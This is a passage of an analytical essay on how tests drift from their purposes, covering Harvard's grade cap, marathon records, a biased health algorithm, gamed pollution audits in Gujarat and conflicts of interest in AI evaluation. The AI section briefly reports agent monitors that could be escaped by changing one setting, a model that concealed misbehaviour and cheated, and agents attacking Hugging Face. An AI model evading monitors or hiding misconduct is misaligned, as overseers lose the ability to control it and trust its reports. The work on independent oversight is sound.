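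The cap may also change what teachers measure. In the year before the vote, 91% of undergraduates in Harvard's theatre, dance and media courses received an A. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms* (2026) describes an acting teacher, Peter Simpson, who has responded by giving more weight to weekly writing, attendance and punctuality. He doesn't yet know how to grade a student who is brilliant on stage but weak in those areas. He may give fewer A's, as the college wants, but give them to the wrong students.

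### Marathon records

Race organisers like records because records bring attention. World Athletics, the sport's governing body, wants times from different races to be comparable, so it controls the conditions. The organisers of the Tokyo Olympics in 2021 paid for a springy track to help runners go faster, and World Athletics' specifications limited how springy it could be. In Laufer and colleagues' model of this case, $P$ is the set of outcomes in which someone breaks a given record, $I_e$ is the set of outcomes the local organisers accept, and $I_s$ is the set the governing body accepts. A record set on an illegally springy track would be in $P$ and $I_e$ but not in $I_s$.

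A third gap does less damage when the evaluator announces it. Eliud Kipchoge's 2019 marathon in Vienna is a real example. He ran 1:59:40, but teams of pacemakers took turns to run with him, and the time did not qualify as a world record. Few people were misled, because everyone knew the event was special. Laufer and colleagues make the same point about Breaking2, Nike's earlier attempt to break two hours, whose publicity drew attention to the pacemakers.

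In 2023 Laufer and colleagues treated it as an open question whether anyone would run a marathon in under two hours in approved conditions. Sabastian Sawe of Kenya did so in London on 26 April 2026, in 1:59:30, and Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia finished 11 seconds behind him. World Athletics confirmed Sawe's time as the world record that July, in *Ratified*. The course was certified and drug testing was compulsory, according to KBC's *Sabastian Sawe’s sub-two-hour marathon ratified by World Athletics*.

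Approved conditions can still change over the years. Sawe's shoes weighed 97 grams, and Macao News' *Sabastian Sawe makes history with record run at London Marathon 2026* (2026) credits Breaking2 with starting the era of carbon-fibre shoes that made such times possible. Delayed Gratification's *A matter of time* asks whether the run was more a triumph of technology and sports science than of the runner. World Athletics' rules work well if the public wants to compare Sawe with Kejelcha on the same day, but they allow too much new technology if it wants to compare him with runners from thirty years ago.

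World Athletics has its own interest in dramatic races, as Laufer and colleagues observed in 2023. In November 2026 it named Sawe's run its Moment of the Year, according to World Athletics' *In his words* (2026). The award doesn't suggest that World Athletics bent any rule for him, but its interest in drama makes it an imperfect stand-in for society. Commercial interests can also support fair conditions, because a record is worth little to a shoe company if people think the runner was doping. Before the Berlin marathon in 2025, Sawe's sponsor Adidas paid the sport's integrity unit £50,000 to test him as often as possible, and he had 25 tests in a few weeks, according to The Irish Times' *Sabastian Sawe breaks two-hour barrier to make history in London Marathon* (2026).

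### A health algorithm that predicted cost

American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are limited, so many hospitals use an algorithm to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

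The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the next. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large teaching hospital from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare each score with what happened to the patient's health.

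Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed a similar pattern. Yet the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, which the researchers attributed to poorer access to care and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients.

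To see how much this mattered, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained their own algorithms on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

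Which gap this is depends on what the evaluator wanted. If it wanted to find the patients with the greatest need and used cost because cost was in the records, this is the second gap, because with perfect information it would have chosen differently. If it wanted to find expensive patients to save money, the algorithm was a good test of what it wanted, and the mismatch with need is the third gap. The scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

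There is some evidence for each. The product's stated purpose was to identify patients with complex health needs. When the researchers told the manufacturer about their finding, it confirmed the result in its own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with them on a remedy. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and predicting a mixture of health and cost cut the excess to 7,758. A test's owner who cares only about cost has little reason to help with such a remedy, except perhaps to avoid bad publicity. On the other hand, the hospital's contracts for the patients in the study allowed it to gain by keeping spending down. The manufacturer and the hospital are both evaluators here, and they could have had different aims.

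The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for need. Doctors record only the illnesses they diagnose, so if Black patients see doctors less often, their records may understate how ill they are. A patient with three serious illnesses may also gain less from extra nursing than a patient with one manageable illness, in which case a programme designed to do the most good would choose the second patient. Society plausibly wanted the places to go to the sickest people, though the public never voted on this.

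### Whose objective counts

Laufer and colleagues warn that society is "not a monolithic actor". The single set $I_s$ is a convenient simplification, because people in the same society can want different things from the same test.

Harvard's dean lists three purposes of grades: to give students useful feedback, to recognise distinction, and to sustain the college's academic mission. The first two can conflict. Suppose 15 students in a class of 25 master the whole course. A teacher who grades for mastery would give 15 A's, but Harvard's cap on A's allows nine. The cap therefore gives six students the wrong grade if society wants to know who learned the material, but 15 A's would not show who stood out. *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026), by The Harvard Crimson's student editors, favours grading for mastery and argues that a common standard does not require a common distribution. It also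 points out that students who enter advanced courses have already distinguished themselves. Rinard (2026) takes a middle position in *I Voted for the Cap on A's*. She teaches philosophy at Harvard, where the share of A's in her subject rose from 30% to 66% in a decade. She voted for the cap, but plans to let everyone who does excellent work earn at least an A-minus.

Employers and graduate schools told Harvard's committee that the university's transcripts had stopped being useful, but nearly 73% of 680 graduating seniors surveyed opposed the cap (EdexLive, *85% of Harvard seniors report GPAs above 3.65*). The seniors were also divided on whether grades were systematically inflated. 45% thought they were, and 39% did not.

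An objective can also be too vague to test, or its parts can conflict. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives education as an example. People want it to produce satisfied adults, capable workers, curious minds and informed citizens. These goals take decades to show results and sometimes conflict, so colleges use grades and completion rates instead, which are poorly correlated with the goals. Manheim argues that incoherent metrics based on incompatible goals are often worse than none. He recommends structured discussion first, in the hope that people can agree on a result they all find acceptable, even if nobody thinks it ideal.

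Discussion may not produce an answer. Suppose that three equally large groups must choose between capping A's, printing class ranks on transcripts, and leaving grades alone:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Ranks | Cap | No change |
| Teachers | Cap | No change | Ranks |
| Students | No change | Ranks | Cap |

Two of the three groups prefer ranks to a cap, two prefer a cap to no change, and two prefer no change to ranks. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can form a cycle like this. Each group has clear preferences, but a majority vote gives society no settled objective for the college to depart from.

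The simplest rule for deciding what society wants is that the body that gave the evaluator its job speaks for society, so the ministry's licensing standard defines $I_s$ for the driving centre. A great advantage of this rule is that outsiders can look up the standard. It also stops critics from calling any test they dislike a betrayal of the public. But a mandate can be indefensible. Until the 1960s, officials in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and many of the legislatures that required the tests wanted that result. Under this rule, those legislatures spoke for society, so an official who failed qualified Black applicants had closed the third gap.

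The people a test affects are another possible authority, but they are often hard to consult. Nobody can ask the cyclists Derek will overtake. Those who are easy to consult, such as learner drivers and Harvard seniors, may have a stake in the result. At Harvard, the teachers who award the grades made the decision, and student leaders complained that students had too little say in the process. The faculty voted against its own convenience, which is some reason to trust it, but any teacher tired of pressure for A's also had a selfish reason to vote for a limit.

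Laufer and colleagues allow for more layers, in which another party oversees each evaluator, and for more than one set of social values. This helps to describe a dispute, but it can't determine who should win, and they don't claim that it can. For most practical purposes, the published mandate is the best place to start, as long as critics can argue that the mandate itself is wrong. Critics should make that argument openly, because accusing a college of breaking its instructions is different from accusing it of following bad ones.

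### The dispute over social consequences

Messick thought these questions were part of validity. In his 1989 chapter *Validity*, he defined validity as a judgment about how well evidence and theory support both the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. Since actions have effects, anyone who validates a test should look at what happens when people use it.

Messick counted harm against a test's validity only when it came from a flaw in the measurement. If a sound mathematics test shows that one district's pupils are far behind, the news may hurt, but the test is still valid. Under this rule, the racial disparity in the health programme was a good reason to examine the algorithm. The examination found that an irrelevant factor, how much care patients had been able to get, had influenced the results.

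In his 1997 article *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*, the American testing specialist James Popham agreed that people should study the effects of tests but objected to calling this validity. He argued that validity is the accuracy of the inferences people draw from scores. If a test correctly shows that a child cannot do long division, that inference is still accurate when a headteacher uses it to humiliate the child. He thought that including a test's effects in the meaning of validity would confuse the teachers and officials who have to use the word.

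Denny Borsboom and two colleagues went further in *The Concept of Validity* (2004), arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. On this view, a thermometer is valid because temperature moves the mercury, however people use the reading. Evidence helps establish whether a test is valid, but validity itself is a fact about the test and the attribute and does not depend on social values. Manheim, who cites the paper, also treats a causal relationship as necessary.

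Suppose the law firm finds a perfect measure of family wealth. Borsboom would have to call it a valid measure of family wealth, and Popham could add that the firm's inference about each applicant's background is accurate. Messick would ask whether the evidence supports hiring lawyers on that basis, which it does only if wealth makes people better at law. So Messick can reject the firm's test as invalid, while his critics need a reason other than validity to object to what the firm is doing.

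Messick's supporters worry that if that other reason has no official place in testing, many companies will validate tests without looking at their effects. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers in the third-grade mathematics study described earlier, argued in 1997 that the use of a test and its consequences were central to validity. The 1999 edition of the American professional standards for testing introduced a compromise, which the 2014 edition kept. Under this compromise, consequences are relevant to validity if they can be traced to a flaw in the test or bear on a claim its makers have made for it, and are otherwise a matter of policy.

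The critics' separation seems clearer, because it lets us say that a test is accurate but that nobody should use it. Treating the third gap as a distinct question also removes much of the separation's danger, since we still have to judge the aim of a test that passes on accuracy. But Messick was right about method. Obermeyer and colleagues found the algorithm's flaw by looking at who got help, and they would have missed it if they had checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost.

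### Measuring the gap when people disagree

If everyone agreed on $I_s$, and if someone could find out the evaluator's aim, the third gap would have a natural size. It would be the probability that a subject is in one set but not in the other:

$$G = \Pr(s \in I_e,\, s \notin I_s) + \Pr(s \notin I_e,\, s \in I_s)$$

When people disagree about the objective, an investigator can calculate $G$ for each version of it. Suppose the owner of the driving centre wants to pass 80 learners in every 100. One official at the ministry cares only about safety and would license 60 of those 80. Another worries about villagers who cannot get to work without a car, and would license 75, including the same 60. The gap is 20 learners in 100 by the first official's standard and five by the second's.

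The officials disagree about 15 learners, but both would reject the other five, and Derek is one of them. The ministry can act on those five without settling the argument. In general, if the rival versions are $I_s^1, \dots, I_s^k$, the share of mistakes that everyone recognises is

$$\Pr(s \in I_e,\, s \text{ in no } I_s^j) + \Pr(s \notin I_e,\, s \text{ in every } I_s^j)$$

This number depends on who is allowed to add a version to the list. If the owner persuades the ministry to include his own view of the public good, which matches $I_e$ exactly, the number drops to zero. An investigator should therefore publish the result for each version as well as the overlap. The number also counts every mistake equally, although licensing a dangerous driver may be much worse than turning away a safe one.

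$I_e$ is also hard to find, because evaluators may not describe their aims honestly. Watching how they respond when their incentives change can help reveal it. Harvard gave fewer A's after one critical report, which showed that the earlier grades had not come from a fixed standard of merit, though it did not show what the right standard would be.

The health study comes closest to this kind of measurement. Obermeyer and colleagues had records of cost and illness for the same patients, so they could show how the choice between them changed who got help. A transcript with only letter grades does not allow a similar comparison between mastery and distinction. Harvard will soon have some of the data needed for that comparison, because its faculty also voted, 498 to 157, to calculate an average percentile rank for each student. The college will use the ranks to award honours and prizes but leave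 them off the transcripts that employers see.

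## Gaming by evaluators

An evaluator games a test by designing, running or reporting it to serve the evaluator's interest while presenting it as serving society's. The owner of the driving centre wants Derek to pass and the ministry does not, but that disagreement alone doesn't make the owner a cheat. He could say openly what his test is for, as the organisers of Kipchoge's marathon in Vienna did, and nobody would be misled.

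The owner could do this by making the test too easy. His examiners already mark close following as a minor fault, and he might also send every learner out at ten in the morning, when the roads are empty. The results would still be accurate reports of that test. Or he could keep a proper test and lie about the results, by writing "pass" on the form of a learner who failed or filling in a form for a drive that never took place.

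If the ministry sent its own examiner to retest a random sample of learners on the same roads and by the same rules, it would discover the false reports but not the trick with the empty roads, because Derek would pass again. To discover that trick, somebody has to check whether the test suits its purpose, for example by tracking new drivers for a few years.

An evaluator can also run a fair test several times and publish only the result it likes. The published result is genuine, but it gives a false picture because readers don't see the others.

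### Hiding behind measurement error

In a pollution audit, the "wiggle room" that Laufer and colleagues described can make a false report hard to prove. Suppose a factory emits 160 milligrams of dust per cubic metre of air, the legal limit is 150, and the auditor's readings have a typical error of 15. If the errors follow a bell curve, an honest auditor will get a reading within the limit about one time in four. A report of 148 is therefore not enough on its own to show that the auditor lied.

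The excuse is less believable when there are many readings. An honest auditor who visited 40 such factories would find about 10 within the limit, so luck could not plausibly explain finding 37. But the regulator can calculate this only if it knows what the factories really emit.

It can find out by having someone with no stake in the result measure the same factories again. Let the auditor's reading be

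$$r = t + e - b$$

where $t$ is the true level, $e$ is an error that averages zero, and $b$ is the amount the auditor shaves off. The second person's reading is $r' = t + e'$. If emissions have not changed between the visits, the average of $r - r'$ over many factories is $-b$, because the errors cancel out. The second person's instrument can be just as crude as the auditor's, so long as she has no reason to shade the readings.

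An auditor could also take three readings and report only the lowest. The chance that the reported reading is within the limit then rises from 25% to 58%, and that reading is about 13 milligrams too low on average, though the auditor has not invented anything. The factory's owner could get the same result by hiring three honest auditors and submitting only the report with the lowest reading.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

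In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measured pollution on three visits and sent a report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this system worked and what happened when the researchers changed it with the regulator's help. Auditors and plants told them that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At these prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

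The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new four-part system, and the other 240 stayed on the old one.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" could happen.
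- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant, in standard deviations. They averaged these differences separately for water and air, then combined the two:

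$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{water}} + \Delta_{\text{air}}}{2}$$

A perfect score was zero. Differences in opposite directions cancelled out, so an auditor could in principle have offset understating water pollution by overstating air pollution, but few clients would have wanted their air pollution overstated.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants on the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare how often plants met the limits with how often auditors said they did. The approximate shares below are based on their estimates for all pollutants combined.

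| Plants | Readings within the limit, by backcheck | Readings within the limit, by auditor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

Under the old system, then, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new system cut that by about 80%.

The false readings tended to fall just within the limit. For dust and other particles in the air, 73% of auditors' readings under the old system were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of backchecks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. Documenting a very low reading properly costs money, so an auditor who was making up numbers may have found it easier to report a narrow pass for every plant.

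Honest explanations fit these figures poorly. If plants had been aiming to finish just inside the limit, the backcheck readings would have bunched there too. Plants running more cleanly on audit days, which would be gaming by the subject, is also an unlikely explanation, because plants under both systems knew the dates in advance, yet most of the difference disappeared under the new one. Bad equipment doesn't explain it either. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and a firm with a faulty instrument would have made the same mistakes at both sets of plants. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new system.

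The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants on the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The estimated fall in air pollution could be due to chance, as could the rise of less than 3 points in the share of readings within the limits. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where it found a reading more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

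The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants on the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against the cap because those plants had bad records before the experiment and high readings for other pollutants.

The experiment tested the four parts as one package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The last part, pay for accuracy, may have had an effect of its own, because reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one at the start of the second year, just when that pay began. But the experiment did not randomise the timing, and something else might have changed that January.

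The parts probably also depend on each other. Higher pay without backchecks might have raised auditors' incomes without improving their audits. If plants had still been able to choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have brought auditors business, even with some backchecks. A regulator who copies only the cheapest part would therefore probably get less than a quarter of the benefit.

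The old system had formal safeguards, but plants still got the reports they wanted. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification.

### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Gujarat's old arrangement, in which the audited party directly hires the auditor, is normal in many industries. Duflo and colleagues did not know of a single audit market that works differently. The best-known failure is in credit ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid agencies to rate the securities the banks were selling. According to Kalkar and colleagues, when an agency would not give a security the top rating, the bank went to another agency that would. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages, which collapsed with the housing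 market.

Banks that shop around for credit ratings could get inflated ones even if every agency were honest. If three agencies each had an independent 25% chance of overrating a weak security by mistake, a bank that tried all three would get at least one inflated rating about 58% of the time.

A study by Strobl and Xia (2011), which Duflo and colleagues summarise, suggests that the agencies' own incentives mattered too. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. This is weaker evidence than that from Gujarat, because nobody assigned companies to agencies at random and the more lucrative clients may have differed in other ways. But honest error would not readily explain why the ratings differed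 more for those clients.

An agency's reputation can, however, give it a reason to be accurate, since a rating nobody believes is useless to the client. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They also expect evaluators to behave better where a few large firms share the market, though they note that this was not enough to keep American ratings reliable.

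### AI developers as their own examiners

In Gujarat, the researchers had second measurements of the same plants and could observe the same auditors under different incentives. Either kind of evidence is rarely available in disputes about AI testing, so it is usually much easier to show that an evaluator has a conflict of interest than to show that its results are biased.

AI developers have the clearest conflict of interest, because they test their own models and have reasons to want high scores on tests of skill and low scores on tests of danger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld bad results.

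In March 2026, an employee of METR, an outside testing organisation, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and found several weaknesses nobody had known about, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). For example, the monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape them by changing one setting.

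This shows that Anthropic's own checks were incomplete, but not that anyone deliberately made the results look better. The company had let METR investigate. It has also reported an embarrassing failure of its own tests, which did not detect severe misalignment in a model called Hacker-Opus, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated cyberattack.

An outside evaluator may need the developer's permission to publish, as METR did for its post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI's communications and legal teams would check the post only for confidential information and intellectual property, and it says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But it also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation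 as robust formal oversight.

The content of the post supports METR's account. Besides the cheating described earlier, the post reported that the model had concealed misbehaviour. A company determined to control the message would hardly have approved that disclosure. Still, readers see only the posts that developers have approved, so they can't tell how often a developer might refuse approval.

Evaluators can also face pressure without being refused anything. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* cites Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on the industry's equipment face pressure even when nobody censors them. An evaluator that wants access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. This is a plausible worry about METR, as it is about any evaluator in its position, but it is not evidence that METR has given in to the pressure.

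### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, also had a conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for the original set of problems and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was paying for them.

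Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier, and that it should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set whose solutions OpenAI would not see.

Epoch has apologised for failing to disclose OpenAI's funding. There is no public evidence that the funding changed a question or a score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. An evaluator determined to please its funder would probably not have published that result. The lower score does not show that OpenAI's figure was false, because the two tests used different versions of the model, amounts of computing and sets of problems.

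Access to the problems still matters, because outsiders cannot easily check a verbal promise not to train on them. A developer can also learn something from the problems without training on them, such as which kinds of mathematics to focus on.

### Leaderboards with customers

Some companies that rank AI models also sell services to their developers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses Scale AI, which sells training data and runs a private leaderboard called SEAL. Scale's customers included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranked.

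Bansal and Maini worried that a model might do well on such a leaderboard because the same people had written its training examples and judged its answers. They simulated this with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' staff. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a smaller model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged which copy gave the better response to about 800 new questions.

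| Judge | Preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

On the rating scale that public leaderboards use, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers scored 1003 with GPT-4o as judge and 959 with Claude as judge, a much larger difference than some that developers have boasted about.

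Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. They suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judges work, but it arises only because they divide the same 93 votes by different totals. Each judge cast 803 votes, so if GPT-4o chose its own copy 93 more times than Claude chose it, Claude must have chosen the other copy 93 more times than GPT-4o did. The judges disagree in the direction one would expect from favouritism, but without a neutral judge the experiment can't show whether one or both were biased.

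It also shows that this effect could happen at a company with good intentions, without showing that it has happened at Scale. Bansal and Maini say they do not see it in the SEAL rankings.

There is more direct evidence about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors ask a question, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site's operator let some developers test many private versions of a model and publish only the score they wanted. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, which developers can use to train models to please its visitors.

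As with any repeated submission, luck alone would make the highest score among 27 equally good versions about two standard errors too high. This is selective reporting by the developer, made possible by the evaluator.

The operator replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, that it had publicly described its policy on private testing, and that the paper contained factual errors and exaggerated the effect on scores. Part of that reply is strong, because new votes on a released model will gradually correct a lucky early score, and a version that visitors really prefer deserves its higher place. The argument that any developer could submit unlimited versions is weaker, since a small laboratory may not have 27 versions to submit.

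Private testing took place, and the operator does not deny it. How far it distorted the rankings is still disputed, and nobody has shown that the operator meant to favour particular companies. The operator's critics also had an interest, since several worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check their figures, just as Scale's ties to its customers are a reason to check SEAL's.

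### Safeguards for AI evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for a single independent evaluation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* by Kalkar and colleagues, the evaluator needs enough access to the model, computing power and time. It must also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results, and be open about how it worked. The paper also takes a rule from Stosz and colleagues (2025), who wrote the standard, that people should not evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares.

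Such conditions would have helped METR, whose conclusions OpenAI could legally have blocked. They do less to stop developers from shopping around for a favorable evaluator. A developer could give one evaluator everything the standard requires, dislike the report, and hire a different one the next year.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from choosing a favourable auditor, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They propose a non-profit body to oversee auditors and revoke their accreditation if necessary, modelled on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since 2002.

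Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work permanently inside the company, with access like that of its senior safety staff, and to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would have to tell readers when a removal affected the conclusions. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host evaluators of this kind.

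If a company decides when each assessment takes place, it can game the results by inviting evaluators when it expects to do well. Permanent access would prevent this and give evaluators better evidence. When METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face, they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

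An evaluator who works beside the same people every day may come to share their views. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and having their colleagues outside the company review the findings. Rotation is sensible, but relying on it is risky. Under Gujarat's three-year limit, the next auditor had the same reason to please the plant as the last one.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies be required to pay into a fund, with an independent administrator who would choose and pay the evaluators. Their proposal is the closest to the system that worked in Gujarat.

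| | Gujarat's new system | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The researchers, at random | The fund's administrator |
| Where the money comes from | A central fund raised for the study | Compulsory fees from AI companies |
| Who checks the evaluator | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of readings | An oversight body, which reviews random cases, high-stakes cases and credible complaints |
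| What happens after poor work | Lower pay in the second year | Repeat work at the evaluator's expense, a pause in new work, or loss of its licence |

The checks are the hardest part to copy. The colleges in Gujarat could put a probe in the same chimney and measure the same quantity. Evaluators have no equally settled way to measure whether an AI model is safe, so two competent evaluators may honestly disagree. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many of the standards and tested methods their scheme needs do not exist yet. Until they do, a biased evaluator can present its conclusion as a difference of professional judgment.

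One of their suggestions, that evaluators take proficiency tests like those used by forensic laboratories, would partly avoid this problem. If possible, the tests would be hidden among ordinary cases. An oversight body could plant a known flaw in an AI system and see whether the evaluator finds and reports it. The oversight body would then know the right answer, even without an agreed measure of overall safety. Such tests would catch evaluators who ignore an obvious problem, but would reveal little about how they judge doubtful cases.

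Evaluators and AI company staff often know each other and share ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues worry that this could weaken scrutiny even if no company pays an evaluator directly. An evaluator could also exaggerate a danger because its reputation or donations depend on the public taking that danger seriously. The same disclosure rules should therefore cover evaluators funded by people who want AI development to slow down.

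### Rules in force in December 2026

Little of this is binding on AI companies yet. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, but signing is optional. In the United States, leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed a voluntary accord, which Kalkar and colleagues regard as continued self-regulation.

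Besides California's law on voluntary verifiers, Kalkar and colleagues list other American legislation as of October 2026. California will also require AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut has set up a voluntary pilot with up to five approved verifiers. A company that passes may be able to use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it, which gives companies a reason to volunteer and to hope for a lenient verifier. Virginia has ordered a study. A bill in Ohio and two federal proposals had not become law. One of the federal proposals would require assessments by licensed bodies every six months.

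Illinois has gone furthest, but its compulsory audits do not begin until 2028. The law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the AI companies. But it also requires each developer to "retain" the auditor, so developers still choose who audits them, as companies did under Gujarat's old system.

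## How the three gaps combine

A developer might train its model for a benchmark that measures the wrong skill, then hire an auditor that wants its repeat business. All three gaps would then affect the same result. An error from one gap can cancel an error from another, so closing only one gap can leave society with worse results than before.

### Sixteen classes of state

Laufer and colleagues sort states by whether each belongs to $I_s$, $I_e$, $P$ and $R$. These four yes-or-no questions give $2^4 = 16$ classes, or eight without $R$.

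The learners at the invented driving centre fall into three of the eight combinations. Ruth, who failed from nerves, is in $I_s$ and $I_e$ but not $P$. Derek, the tailgater, is in $I_e$ and $P$ but not $I_s$. Colin and Moira are both in $P$ alone, although he memorised the route and she has never driven in the dark.

Every candidate ends in a state she could reach, so actual candidates fall only in the eight classes inside $R$. The other eight contain states that were out of reach, which still matter to the test's designer. For example, a learner could pass by sending an identical twin who drives well. That state is in $P$ and outside $I_s$, but the centre can mostly ignore it because few learners have a twin. Or suppose Anil can afford only three lessons, which is enough to memorise the route but not to learn to drive. He can then reach a passing state only by gaming the test. Laufer and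 colleagues therefore ask that a good test match society's objective in the states that are likely and feasible, not in every imaginable state.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the law firm that uses a golf test to select people from affluent families. All the numbers here are invented.

| Good lawyer ($I_s$) | Firm wants her ($I_e$) | Passes ($P$) | Applicants | Right result for the firm? | Right result for society? |
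|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50 | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | 100 | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 200 | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 80 | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | 20 | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | 40 | No | No |
| No | No | No | 360 | Yes | Yes |

The test gives the result the firm wants for 790 applicants, or 79%, and the result society wants for 630, or 63%.

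Now suppose the firm finds a perfect test of family background. It would eliminate all 210 of its mistakes and pass exactly the 300 people it wants. But the firm and society agree about only 600 of the 1,000 applicants, so agreement with society would fall from 63% to 60%.

Of the 210 mistakes, 90 were bad for society too. In 50 of these, a good lawyer the firm wanted failed, perhaps because they were ill on the day, and in the other 40, a weak lawyer the firm didn't want passed, perhaps by lying about their experience. Society gains when the firm corrects these 90 mistakes. The other 120 accidentally gave society the result it wanted, so correcting them creates 120 new errors for society.

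If $D$ counts the applicants on whom two sets disagree, and $C$ counts those for whom the two disagreements cancel, then

$$D(P, I_s) = D(P, I_e) + D(I_e, I_s) - 2C$$

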